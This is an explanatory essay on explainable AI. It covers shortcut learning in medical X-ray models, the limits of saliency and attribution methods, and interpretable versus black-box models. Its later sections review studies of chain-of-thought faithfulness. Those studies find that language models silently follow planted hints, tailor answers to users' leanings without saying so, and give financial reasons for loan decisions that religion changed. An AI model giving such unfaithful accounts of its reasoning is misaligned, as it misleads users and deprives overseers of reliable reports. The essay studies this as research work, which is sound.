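Developers now often build a small classifier on top of a large model that someone else trained to represent images as numbers. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, reports a similar fault in one of these shared models, PubMedCLIP. The researchers used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as alike, and found that PubMedCLIP was matching X-rays of infected patients by text-like annotations in both images. Any classifier built on PubMedCLIP may inherit this fault, even if its developer never used a labelled X-ray.

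### When nobody knows what to look for

The Washington team had a good idea of what might be wrong before it looked at a saliency map. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user has no such idea. They deliberately trained faulty models so that they would know the correct explanation in advance.

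The models estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds. To make the faulty versions, the researchers added a spurious signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one case, every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty had the tag. They then added the signal to clean images that a model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85 percent of its answers switched to the class associated with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10 percent did so for every signal.

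They tested three families of post-hoc explanation: four feature attribution methods, a ranking of training images by influence, and concept activation. In concept activation, a user supplies example images of a concept, such as a wrist or a hospital tag, and the method measures how sensitive the output is to that concept.

The methods worked fairly well when the user knew about a visible signal and looked for it. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty models' attribution maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. When the signal was a blurred background, the scores were 0.13 to 0.21, so attribution largely failed even when the user knew what to look for.

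A user who did not know about the tag might look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues found that none of the methods then reliably exposed the fault. Concept scores for finger joints and wrists looked much the same for faulty and sound models. The ranking of training images could even be falsely reassuring, because the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class more often when the model was faulty. The evidence on attribution is less clear. With three of the four methods, maps from faulty and sound models differed on untagged hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own standard. But an auditor usually has no sound model to compare with, and the faulty model's map does not necessarily look wrong on its own.

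An experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, supports the same conclusion. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The median rating for a faulty model was 4 without explanations. Among participants who had not heard about possible spurious signals, the median was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made these participants more doubtful but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had heard about the signals, only concept activation lowered the median to 2.

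Attribution methods also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged hand X-rays to sound models, which ignored the tag, but the attribution maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map highlighting only the tag.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger experiment with five attribution methods. They trained models to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, which made it useless, and in a third there were no watermarks. All five methods highlighted the watermark on test images, even for models trained without watermarks. Whether the image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly a map highlighted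 that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the model at all.

Letters on an X-ray are conspicuous, so saliency maps that highlight them are weak evidence that a model uses them. DeGrave and colleagues have much stronger evidence because they also swapped the letters. Text-like annotations are just as conspicuous, so the finding about PubMedCLIP needs a similar check, which would remove the annotations and measure whether the X-rays still match.

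### Combining explanations, experts and direct tests

Post-hoc explanations are therefore better for checking a suspected weakness than for finding an unsuspected one. Researchers found the asthma rule unexpectedly, but they could read every rule in that model, and its inputs were ones a doctor could understand. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, tested explanations of image models, whose inputs are pixels.

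A team should start by listing what might be wrong, with help from people who know how the data came about. A radiographer may know that patients too ill to stand are X-rayed with a different machine. A doctor who had never seen a model could have said which pneumonia patients go straight to intensive care. The team should also ask whether positive and negative cases came from the same places.

Before trusting an explanation tool, the team can plant a fault in a model and check whether the tool finds it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes such a test on a model that recognises emotions in speech. The researchers added coughs to the happy recordings only, and the AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943. A good explanation of the new model should point to the coughs. The team should also train a model on recordings where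 coughs are equally common for every emotion. If the tool highlights the coughs just as strongly in this model, its highlights are not evidence of a fault.

The team can then apply the tool to the real model. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output the signal would favour. The team needs more than a few cases. Joseph Janizek, one of the Washington researchers, told the Allen School that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only over many.

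Experts also have to judge what the tool finds. *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping* used attribution on a model that sorts breast cancers into genetic subtypes, and found that it relied heavily on two laboratory markers, PR and HER2. According to the study, this could lead the model to assign too many tumours to certain subtypes. But both markers are medically relevant, unlike a hospital tag, so relying on them is not a fault in itself. A pathologist would need to compare the model's answers with genetic tests of the same tumours.

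A direct test changes the suspected signal and keeps everything else the same, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the letters. The opposite test removes what the model should need. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study that covered the lungs in chest X-rays and found that some COVID-19 models performed as well as before. Some direct tests don't require an explanation of the model, such as the Michigan check on whether the sepsis model was picking up doctors' suspicions.

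Other tests can find signals that are hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that respond only to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these models can distinguish infected from uninfected patients, the data contain a shortcut. The researchers found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Finding a shortcut in the data gives the team something specific to test, but it does not prove that a particular model uses that shortcut.

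After a repair, the team needs to repeat the tests, because another input may stand in for the deleted one. Wheezing might stand in for asthma, for example, and service numbers could stand in for citizenship in the Dutch benefits model. The repaired model may also look worse on the old records. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the model that had learned to use the watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same misleading pattern, compared with 0.89 for a model trained on evenly distributed watermarks. A team choosing between them on those results would have picked the faulty model. When the watermarks in the test images were evenly distributed, the faulty model's AUC fell to 0.79, while the other's stayed at 0.89.

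## Why an explanation can mislead

An explanation that a busy person can understand is usually far simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out. Rao (2025) proves a formal version of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao defines an explanation as a rule that takes the same inputs as the model and gives an output to compare with the model's. "The bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their income" qualifies, because anyone can apply it to a new applicant and compare the result with the model's decision.

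### Simple explanations of complex models

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A one-line program can print a million zeros, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. The choice of programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator from one language to another.

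Let K(f) be the complexity of the model f, K(g) the complexity of the explanation g, and c a constant that depends only on the language. The theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

To prove the theorem, suppose that the explanation g matches the model f on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) can't be larger than K(g). But K(g) is smaller than K(f) by assumption, so the explanation and the model must differ on at least one input.

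The comparison is between the explanation and the shortest program that does the same job as the model, which may be much smaller than the model's own file. For example, if a neural network with a million weights has only learned to add two numbers, "it adds them" is a perfect explanation.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error in those explanations. Without restrictions, models can become too complex for a person to follow, and any explanation simple enough to understand will then be wrong somewhere. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, tolerate some error in explanations, or stop expecting people to understand the explanations. On this view, a complex model cannot meet a legal requirement for "full explainability".

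The proof of this three-way conflict has a gap. The theorem guarantees only one mismatch, and Rao's lower bound on the worst error is the smallest amount by which a single output could change. For a risk score from 1 to 20, that could be an error of one point for one family. The bound does not grow as the model becomes more complex, so the proof doesn't rule out a negligible error even for a very complex model.

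Whether the mismatches matter depends on how many there are and which applicants they affect. Suppose the rule about debts agrees with the bank's model for 97 percent of applicants. If the other 3 percent are borderline cases, the rule is a fair summary. But if they are recent immigrants whom the model rejects regardless of their debts, the rule leaves out what an auditor needs to know. The average rate of agreement hides this, just as average accuracy can hide a model's poor performance on one group.

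Some functions have no good short explanation. Rao considers one that assigns yes or no to every possible input at random, and counts the short programs that could be used to match it. The count implies that an explanation less than about 18 percent as long as the function almost certainly gets at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. Rao claims this for nearly every explanation shorter than the function, but the calculation doesn't support that broader claim. The random function is an extreme case, because a model that makes useful predictions captures some regularity in its data.

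An explanation can be simpler if it only has to cover cases close to one applicant. For a given length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate in its own area as the best explanation of the whole model. Rao also argues that local explanations stay short, but the proof works only for small neighbourhoods. If the model's output changes gradually, "the risk is about 60 percent" is accurate for everyone similar enough to the applicant, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

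Program length is a poor guide to what people find easy. A price list with 5,000 entries needs a long program, but any customer can look up a price. A few lines of code can scramble a password so thoroughly that nobody can predict the result. Rao leaves measures closer to human understanding, and tests on real models, to future work. The theorem is a good reason to ask how often an explanation departs from its model, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

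### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

A second theorem concerns explanations that organisations already use. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, has both, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

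A method is complete if the attributions for a case add up to the model's output for that case minus its average output over a baseline, a set of reference cases such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable. Completeness, for example, means the attributions account for the whole difference between an applicant's risk and the average.

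Take two models with a single input, f(x) = x and g(x) = 2 − x. The case to explain is x = 1, and the baseline consists of the values 0 and 2, equally likely. With only one input, completeness fixes its attribution:

attribution under f = f(1) − ½ × [f(0) + f(2)] = 1 − ½ × (0 + 2) = 0

attribution under g = g(1) − ½ × [g(0) + g(2)] = 1 − ½ × (2 + 0) = 0

Both models also give the same output, 1. But raising x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. Someone who wants a higher output and sees only the attribution can't tell whether to raise or lower x. They might conclude that x makes no difference, although it is the only input either model uses.

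With straight lines, this happens only because the case sits at the average of the baseline. At x = 1.5, the attributions are 0.5 for f and −0.5 for g, so their signs show which line is rising and which is falling. If a model bends, its attribution can still mislead at that point. For example, suppose h rises in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls in a straight line back to 1 at x = 2. At x = 1.5, its output is 1.5 and its attribution is 1.5 − ½ × (1 + 1) = 0.5. Both are the same as f's, even though f is rising there and h is falling.

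The general proof uses the same trick. Bilodeau and colleagues keep a model's behaviour near the case fixed and bend it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they like. A user who has only the attribution then can't tell a model that behaves one way near the case from a model that behaves another way. In the language of testing,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both figures are for the least favourable models. A coin toss does equally well, so no complete and linear method can guarantee better than guessing.

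The theorem holds under two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. The second is that the models are flexible enough for the proof to work. Ordinary neural networks are, but a model restricted to straight lines isn't.

The attributions are still calculated correctly. The zero for f means that the output equals the baseline average. The mistake is to use it to answer a different question, such as whether changing the input would change the output. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials made this inference when it took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

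The theorem concerns worst-case models, and real ones might behave better, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They checked these predictions by changing the input and running the model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

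The researchers propose changing the input and seeing what the model does, as they did to find the right answers. In one example, they want to know whether a model's output moves by more than 1 percent when ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, change by 5 percent. If there is a known limit to how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the model will detect such sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A single input would need no more than about a dozen runs. The number grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so nobody could check a whole X-ray this way. It helps to already suspect a particular feature, as the Washington team did when it swapped the letters on chest X-rays.

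### When methods disagree

Many data scientists run several explanation methods and hope that the results agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found conflicting results. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

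The researchers then measured the disagreement, using six attribution methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news stories by topic. Most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank less than 10 percent of the time among the 11 words each method ranked most important.

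For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether they scored patches or individual pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP, both scoring patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.001 for two methods that scored individual pixels.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, mostly experienced users of these methods, pairs of explanations for the defendant model and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When the explanations conflicted and one came from the version of SHAP in the study, people chose it about two-thirds of the time. This popularity is weak evidence that SHAP is reliable, given its poor results in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

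Conflicting attributions can both be correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as which reference case a method compares with or what it puts in place of an unknown input. Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives the half of applicants with low earnings a 60 percent risk and the other half a 20 percent risk. All the low earners live in the east of the city and all the high earners in the west. The average risk is 40 percent, so SHAP has to divide up the extra 20 points that the model gives a low earner.

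If the software replaces an unknown income with one drawn from all applicants, income gets 20 points and address gets none. If it draws only from applicants with the same kind of address, the address reveals the income, and income and address get 10 points each. The 20–0 split shows that the model doesn't use the address, while the 10–10 split shows that the address is enough to predict the output, which matters to someone looking for indirect discrimination. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two calculations are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

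*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between attribution methods to inputs that depend on each other or have a joint effect, and describes a way to find groups of cases for which the methods agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports that, across 24 datasets, models that made the same predictions could receive substantially different attributions. The attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but often did not between a tree-based model and a linear one. A bank that replaced its model with an equally accurate one of another type might therefore give the same applicant the same decision for different stated reasons. The attribution method need not be at fault, because two models can make the same prediction in every recorded case and still compute it differently.

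Developers can hide a model's bias by manipulating its explanations, so the seller's account of which inputs affected a decision is weak evidence that the system is fair.

### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that organisations should stop explaining unreadable models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, so a separate, simpler one has to be wrong somewhere. Rao's theorem makes the same point formally. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, adds that organisations don't have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. According to them, most methods predict about equally well from tabular data, such as a spreadsheet, and even image models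 can become much more interpretable without losing accuracy.

For tabular data, this described 2021 better than it describes 2026. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 51 small and medium-sized datasets. *TabAbax*, a report from November 2026, gives results for 99 model versions. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines one measure as the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. A lower figure is better.

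| Model | Can a person read it? | Average amount by which the best model's error is lower |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | No | 3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | No | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Yes, as graphs | 21% |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 23% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 35% |

The explainable boosting machine is a descendant of the model that exposed the asthma rule. It is nearly as accurate as XGBoost, long a standard choice for tabular data, and slightly more accurate than a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so there is little reason to use either of those for accuracy alone. Models such as LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, which their developers trained in advance on other tables, have a larger lead. If a readable model had an AUC of 0.850, and we measure error as the distance from a perfect 1, a model with 21 percent less error would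 have an AUC of about 0.882, an improvement a hospital might well consider worth having.

Earlier comparisons were more favourable to readable models. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) questions whether readable models are less accurate, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), in its review of related work, calls that analysis strong evidence against the assumption. An earlier study by members of Kruschel and Hambauer's group, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional ones and found no strict trade-off. These results are compatible with the table, where the additive model is also competitive with traditional models.

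How well a readable model performs depends heavily on its type. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97, where 1 is perfect. On another, logistic regression scored 0.70, close to XGBoost's 0.72. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends mainly on combinations of several inputs. It is hard to predict which readable model will do best. When Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently ahead at sorting cases into classes.

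Defenders of readable models can fairly object that the benchmark assumes new cases resemble the old ones. Erickson and colleagues deliberately leave out distribution shift. A model can score better on such a test by using any pattern in the records, including the asthma rule. Some of the extra accuracy could therefore vanish or do harm once people act on the output, and the scores don't show how much.

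Models described as readable may not be readable in practice. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs in modern additive models are often so jagged that practitioners can't interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative adds together a few smooth hills and valleys, each showing the joint effect of at most two inputs. This can reduce accuracy. On California house prices, its typical error was about 27 percent larger than that of an explainable boosting machine that also used pairs of inputs. On a diabetes dataset, its AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.824 compared with 0.831. A deployer should therefore ask the people who will check the model to read its graphs before accepting lower accuracy for the sake of interpretability.

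The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin and colleagues cite several networks that gained interpretability without losing accuracy, but *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests, without measuring it, that the accuracy gap may be wider for tasks with very many inputs or subtle patterns. These image networks are also interpretable in a weaker sense. Some justify a classification by showing similar patches from training images. A radiologist can look at the patches but cannot follow how the network judged them similar. For open-ended text, there is no interpretable substitute for a language model, and whether such a model can describe its own reasoning accurately is a separate question.

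A deployer with tabular data can compare models on their own cases without settling the general dispute. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, adding complexity in steps and measuring the gain from each step. If the unreadable model performs better on those cases, the deployer can ask whether the difference would change enough decisions to justify losing readable rules.

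### Relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required an explanation of how a treatment works before doctors can use it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work is no substitute for evidence that it does. London holds that a model people can't understand should be acceptable if careful testing shows that it is accurate and reliable for a specific use.

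In 2021 the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explanations of individual decisions a "false hope" for health care. A heat map on an X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing which feature there influenced the model. The feature could be a sign of disease, the edge of the heart or something irrelevant, but doctors tend to assume it is the one they would have looked for. The researchers recommend validating models thoroughly in many settings instead. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues support their doubts, since no explanation method did much better than guessing on images.

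Accuracy tests can also miss dangerous rules. Held-out records could not show that the asthma rule in the pneumonia models was dangerous, and neither could records from other hospitals that gave asthma patients urgent care. Even a silent trial would have confirmed the rule, because doctors would have kept treating these patients urgently while the model ran unseen. Only a trial in which the model decided whom to send home would have exposed the danger, but it would have put patients at risk, whereas reading the rule was quicker and harmed nobody.

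London's supporters can answer that the hospital would have been testing the wrong claim. The records supported a forecast of deaths under existing care, but not a decision to withdraw that care. A deployer could notice this difference without inspecting how the model works, by writing down what it will rely on the model for. But someone would still have to think of asthma patients, or of another group that gets special treatment. The researchers noticed the asthma patients because they had a readable model.

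The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but the same sepsis software needed very different alert thresholds in different hospitals. Developers also update models, and the records fed into them change. A standard based on testing therefore has to include repeated local tests. Most products don't yet meet such a standard, since hardly any authorised AI medical devices have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. London's argument doesn't justify a hospital's use of a system when the only evidence for it is a good AUC from its developer.

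### Asking narrower questions

Some researchers would keep post-hoc explanations but expect less of them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and other checks. The question "Why did the model refuse this applicant?" has no single answer, as the calculations for income and address show. But anyone with access to the model can lower the applicant's debt by $4,000 and run the model again to find out whether it would have accepted them.

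The main argument for using explanations to choose what to test is that they save time. An X-ray has too many pixels to test in every combination, but if saliency maps keep highlighting the corner of the image, testers can start there. If the hint is wrong, a direct test will show it, and the testers will have wasted some effort.

Critics can reply that an attribution adds nothing if changing the debt answers the question directly, and that it may mislead if nobody runs that test. Adebayo and colleagues also found that explanations give poor hints about faults nobody suspects, so a clean-looking map does not justify skipping a test. These objections are convincing against using an attribution as a finding, for example in a letter that tells an applicant why the bank refused a loan, but less convincing against an engineer using one to choose the next ten experiments.

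Answering narrow questions about a model also leaves questions about the world unanswered. The pneumonia researchers could have changed the entry for asthma and run the model again to confirm that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. But they still needed doctors to tell them that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care.

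## Whether a language model can explain its own answers

Unlike a sepsis score, a language model can respond when a user asks for its reasons, and the response is usually clear and fluent. Suppose a purchasing manager uploads a 60-page supply contract and asks whether the company can leave it early without a penalty. The model answers yes and, when asked why, replies that clause 14 lets either side leave with 30 days' notice.

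The model wrote that reason after its answer, so it is an argument to check against the contract. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This can show where the model misread a date or added up the wrong figures, if the answer depended on those steps. The manager may also get a stated confidence, such as "90 percent sure", which is a forecast the deployer can score against the model's past answers. The model may also cite a page of the contract, but the passage may or may not support the answer.

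None of these is a direct record of what the model computed. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates its reasons by the same process as its answers, without access to information about how that process works. They recommend treating such reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. That is enough for the purchasing manager, who can check whether clause 14 lets the company leave. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model favours certain suppliers needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the model's decision process. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

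### Testing with hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they count the answer as influenced by the hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

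In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, so in most cases a person reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

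In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of hint to test 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. For hints about a professor's opinion, 53.9 percent of cases passed when a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, but 97.3 percent passed under a looser method that also accepted matching keywords. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the method of judging as well as the model, so rates from two developers may not be comparable.

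In its reasoning, the model acknowledged 79.4 percent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 percent of hints that it had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The second kind is more like ordinary office use, where people often paste a model's previous answer into a new question.

Users who read only the final answer miss even more. By a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Deployers may not be able to see the full reasoning, because developers have reasons to withhold it, including the risk that competitors will train models on it.

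### Newer models and harder hints

Models released since then still follow simple hints without mentioning them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models on science questions that each could usually answer correctly. One hint was a label next to the question that gave a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 silently chose that answer 38 percentage points more often than it did without the label. The difference was only 3 points for two of the open-weight models.

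The researchers then replaced the label with a puzzle that the model had to solve to find the suggested answer. For GPT-5.5, the difference fell to 5 points, and for most models it was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them. This is probably because a model has to write out a calculation that it can't do in one step. However, some models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't solve them, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

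This suggests that the purchasing manager can learn more from the written reasoning when the model adds up two years of penalties than when it judges whether a clause is fair. But models need written steps for fewer and fewer tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that this model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

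Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence can also depend on where the influence came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's leanings, such as political views, and asked for an opinion. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had apparently fetched, such as emails or browsing history. When an answer matched the user's leanings, every model's reasoning was less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer if the evidence had come through the tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

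Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently tailored more answers to evidence in the user's message. A company whose system searches its email should therefore plant test hints in the emails as well as in the question.

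Hint tests mainly detect reasons that a model constructs for an answer it has already reached. Davies and Bearman describe two other kinds of test. One cuts or alters the written reasoning and checks whether the answer gets worse, as it should if the answer depended on those steps. The other rewords the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If accuracy drops, the answer depended on the exact wording in a way that a reader could not see. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic's own scores show that unfaithful reasoning persists but is less common in its more powerful models.

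### Influences that nobody planted

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that use different arguments to support the same answer to contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer yes when the manager asks whether contract A ends before contract B, and yes again when asked whether B ends before A. Someone who saw only one of the arguments could find it sound.

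Comparing pairs of cases can reveal such influences. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest factors that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, then made pairs of applications meant to differ in only one of those factors. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model rejected one version, citing the ratio of debt to income as a decisive problem, but approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't give religion as a reason either time.

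One such pair proves little, because a model's answers can vary by chance. The researchers therefore compared how many applications the model approved only with the sentence and how many it approved only without it. If the sentence had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. When the decision changed, only 12.4 percent of responses cited religion. An auditor who read the reasoning would have found an acceptable financial argument nearly every time.

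### Whether a reason predicts the next answer

A stated reason can still be informative about what a model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for a decision and a reason, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then tried to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. They did this once without the reason and once with it. The measure of success was

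gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictions are 80 percent accurate without the model's reason and 86 percent accurate with it, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. Gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the 18 models. A model's own reasons also helped slightly more than reasons written by other models that had given the same answer. This is some evidence that a model has special information about its own decisions.

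Between 5 and 15 percent of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that used them got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), concluded that such explanations can't generally be trusted because their faithfulness depends so much on the model and the task. The newer results are compatible with that, since the average gain was 43 percent for diabetes cases but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas. A deployer can run a small version of the test by using the stated reason to predict the model's answer to a similar case, then comparing the prediction with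 the actual answer. For example, if the stated reason the company can leave is clause 14, the answer should change for a contract without that clause.

### Looking inside the model

Even a person with the complete reasoning can't easily see which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from each step of their reasoning 50 times and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which made no difference. It later wrote that the error might be in the position of point A, which raised the chance of its final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that read the reasoning were also poor at picking out the steps that mattered.

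Other tools read the numbers inside a model as it works. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used them to estimate when nine open-weight models settled on an answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the written reasoning. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing as if it were still working after it had settled on an answer. The method is better at detecting when a model settles on an answer than at identifying what the answer means, and it can miss answers that the model represents in more complicated ways.

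Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that it ended in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation is unfaithful, but it could still do well on Mayne and colleagues' test because it would help someone predict the model's answers to other sums. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

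These tools can show that a particular explanation is wrong, and developers use them to investigate whether a model treats a situation as a test. A deployer can't yet use them to fully explain an ordinary answer about a long contract. They also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. The company can ask the developer what it has found with these tools, but it will have to check the answers it gets without seeing inside the model.

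### Stated confidence

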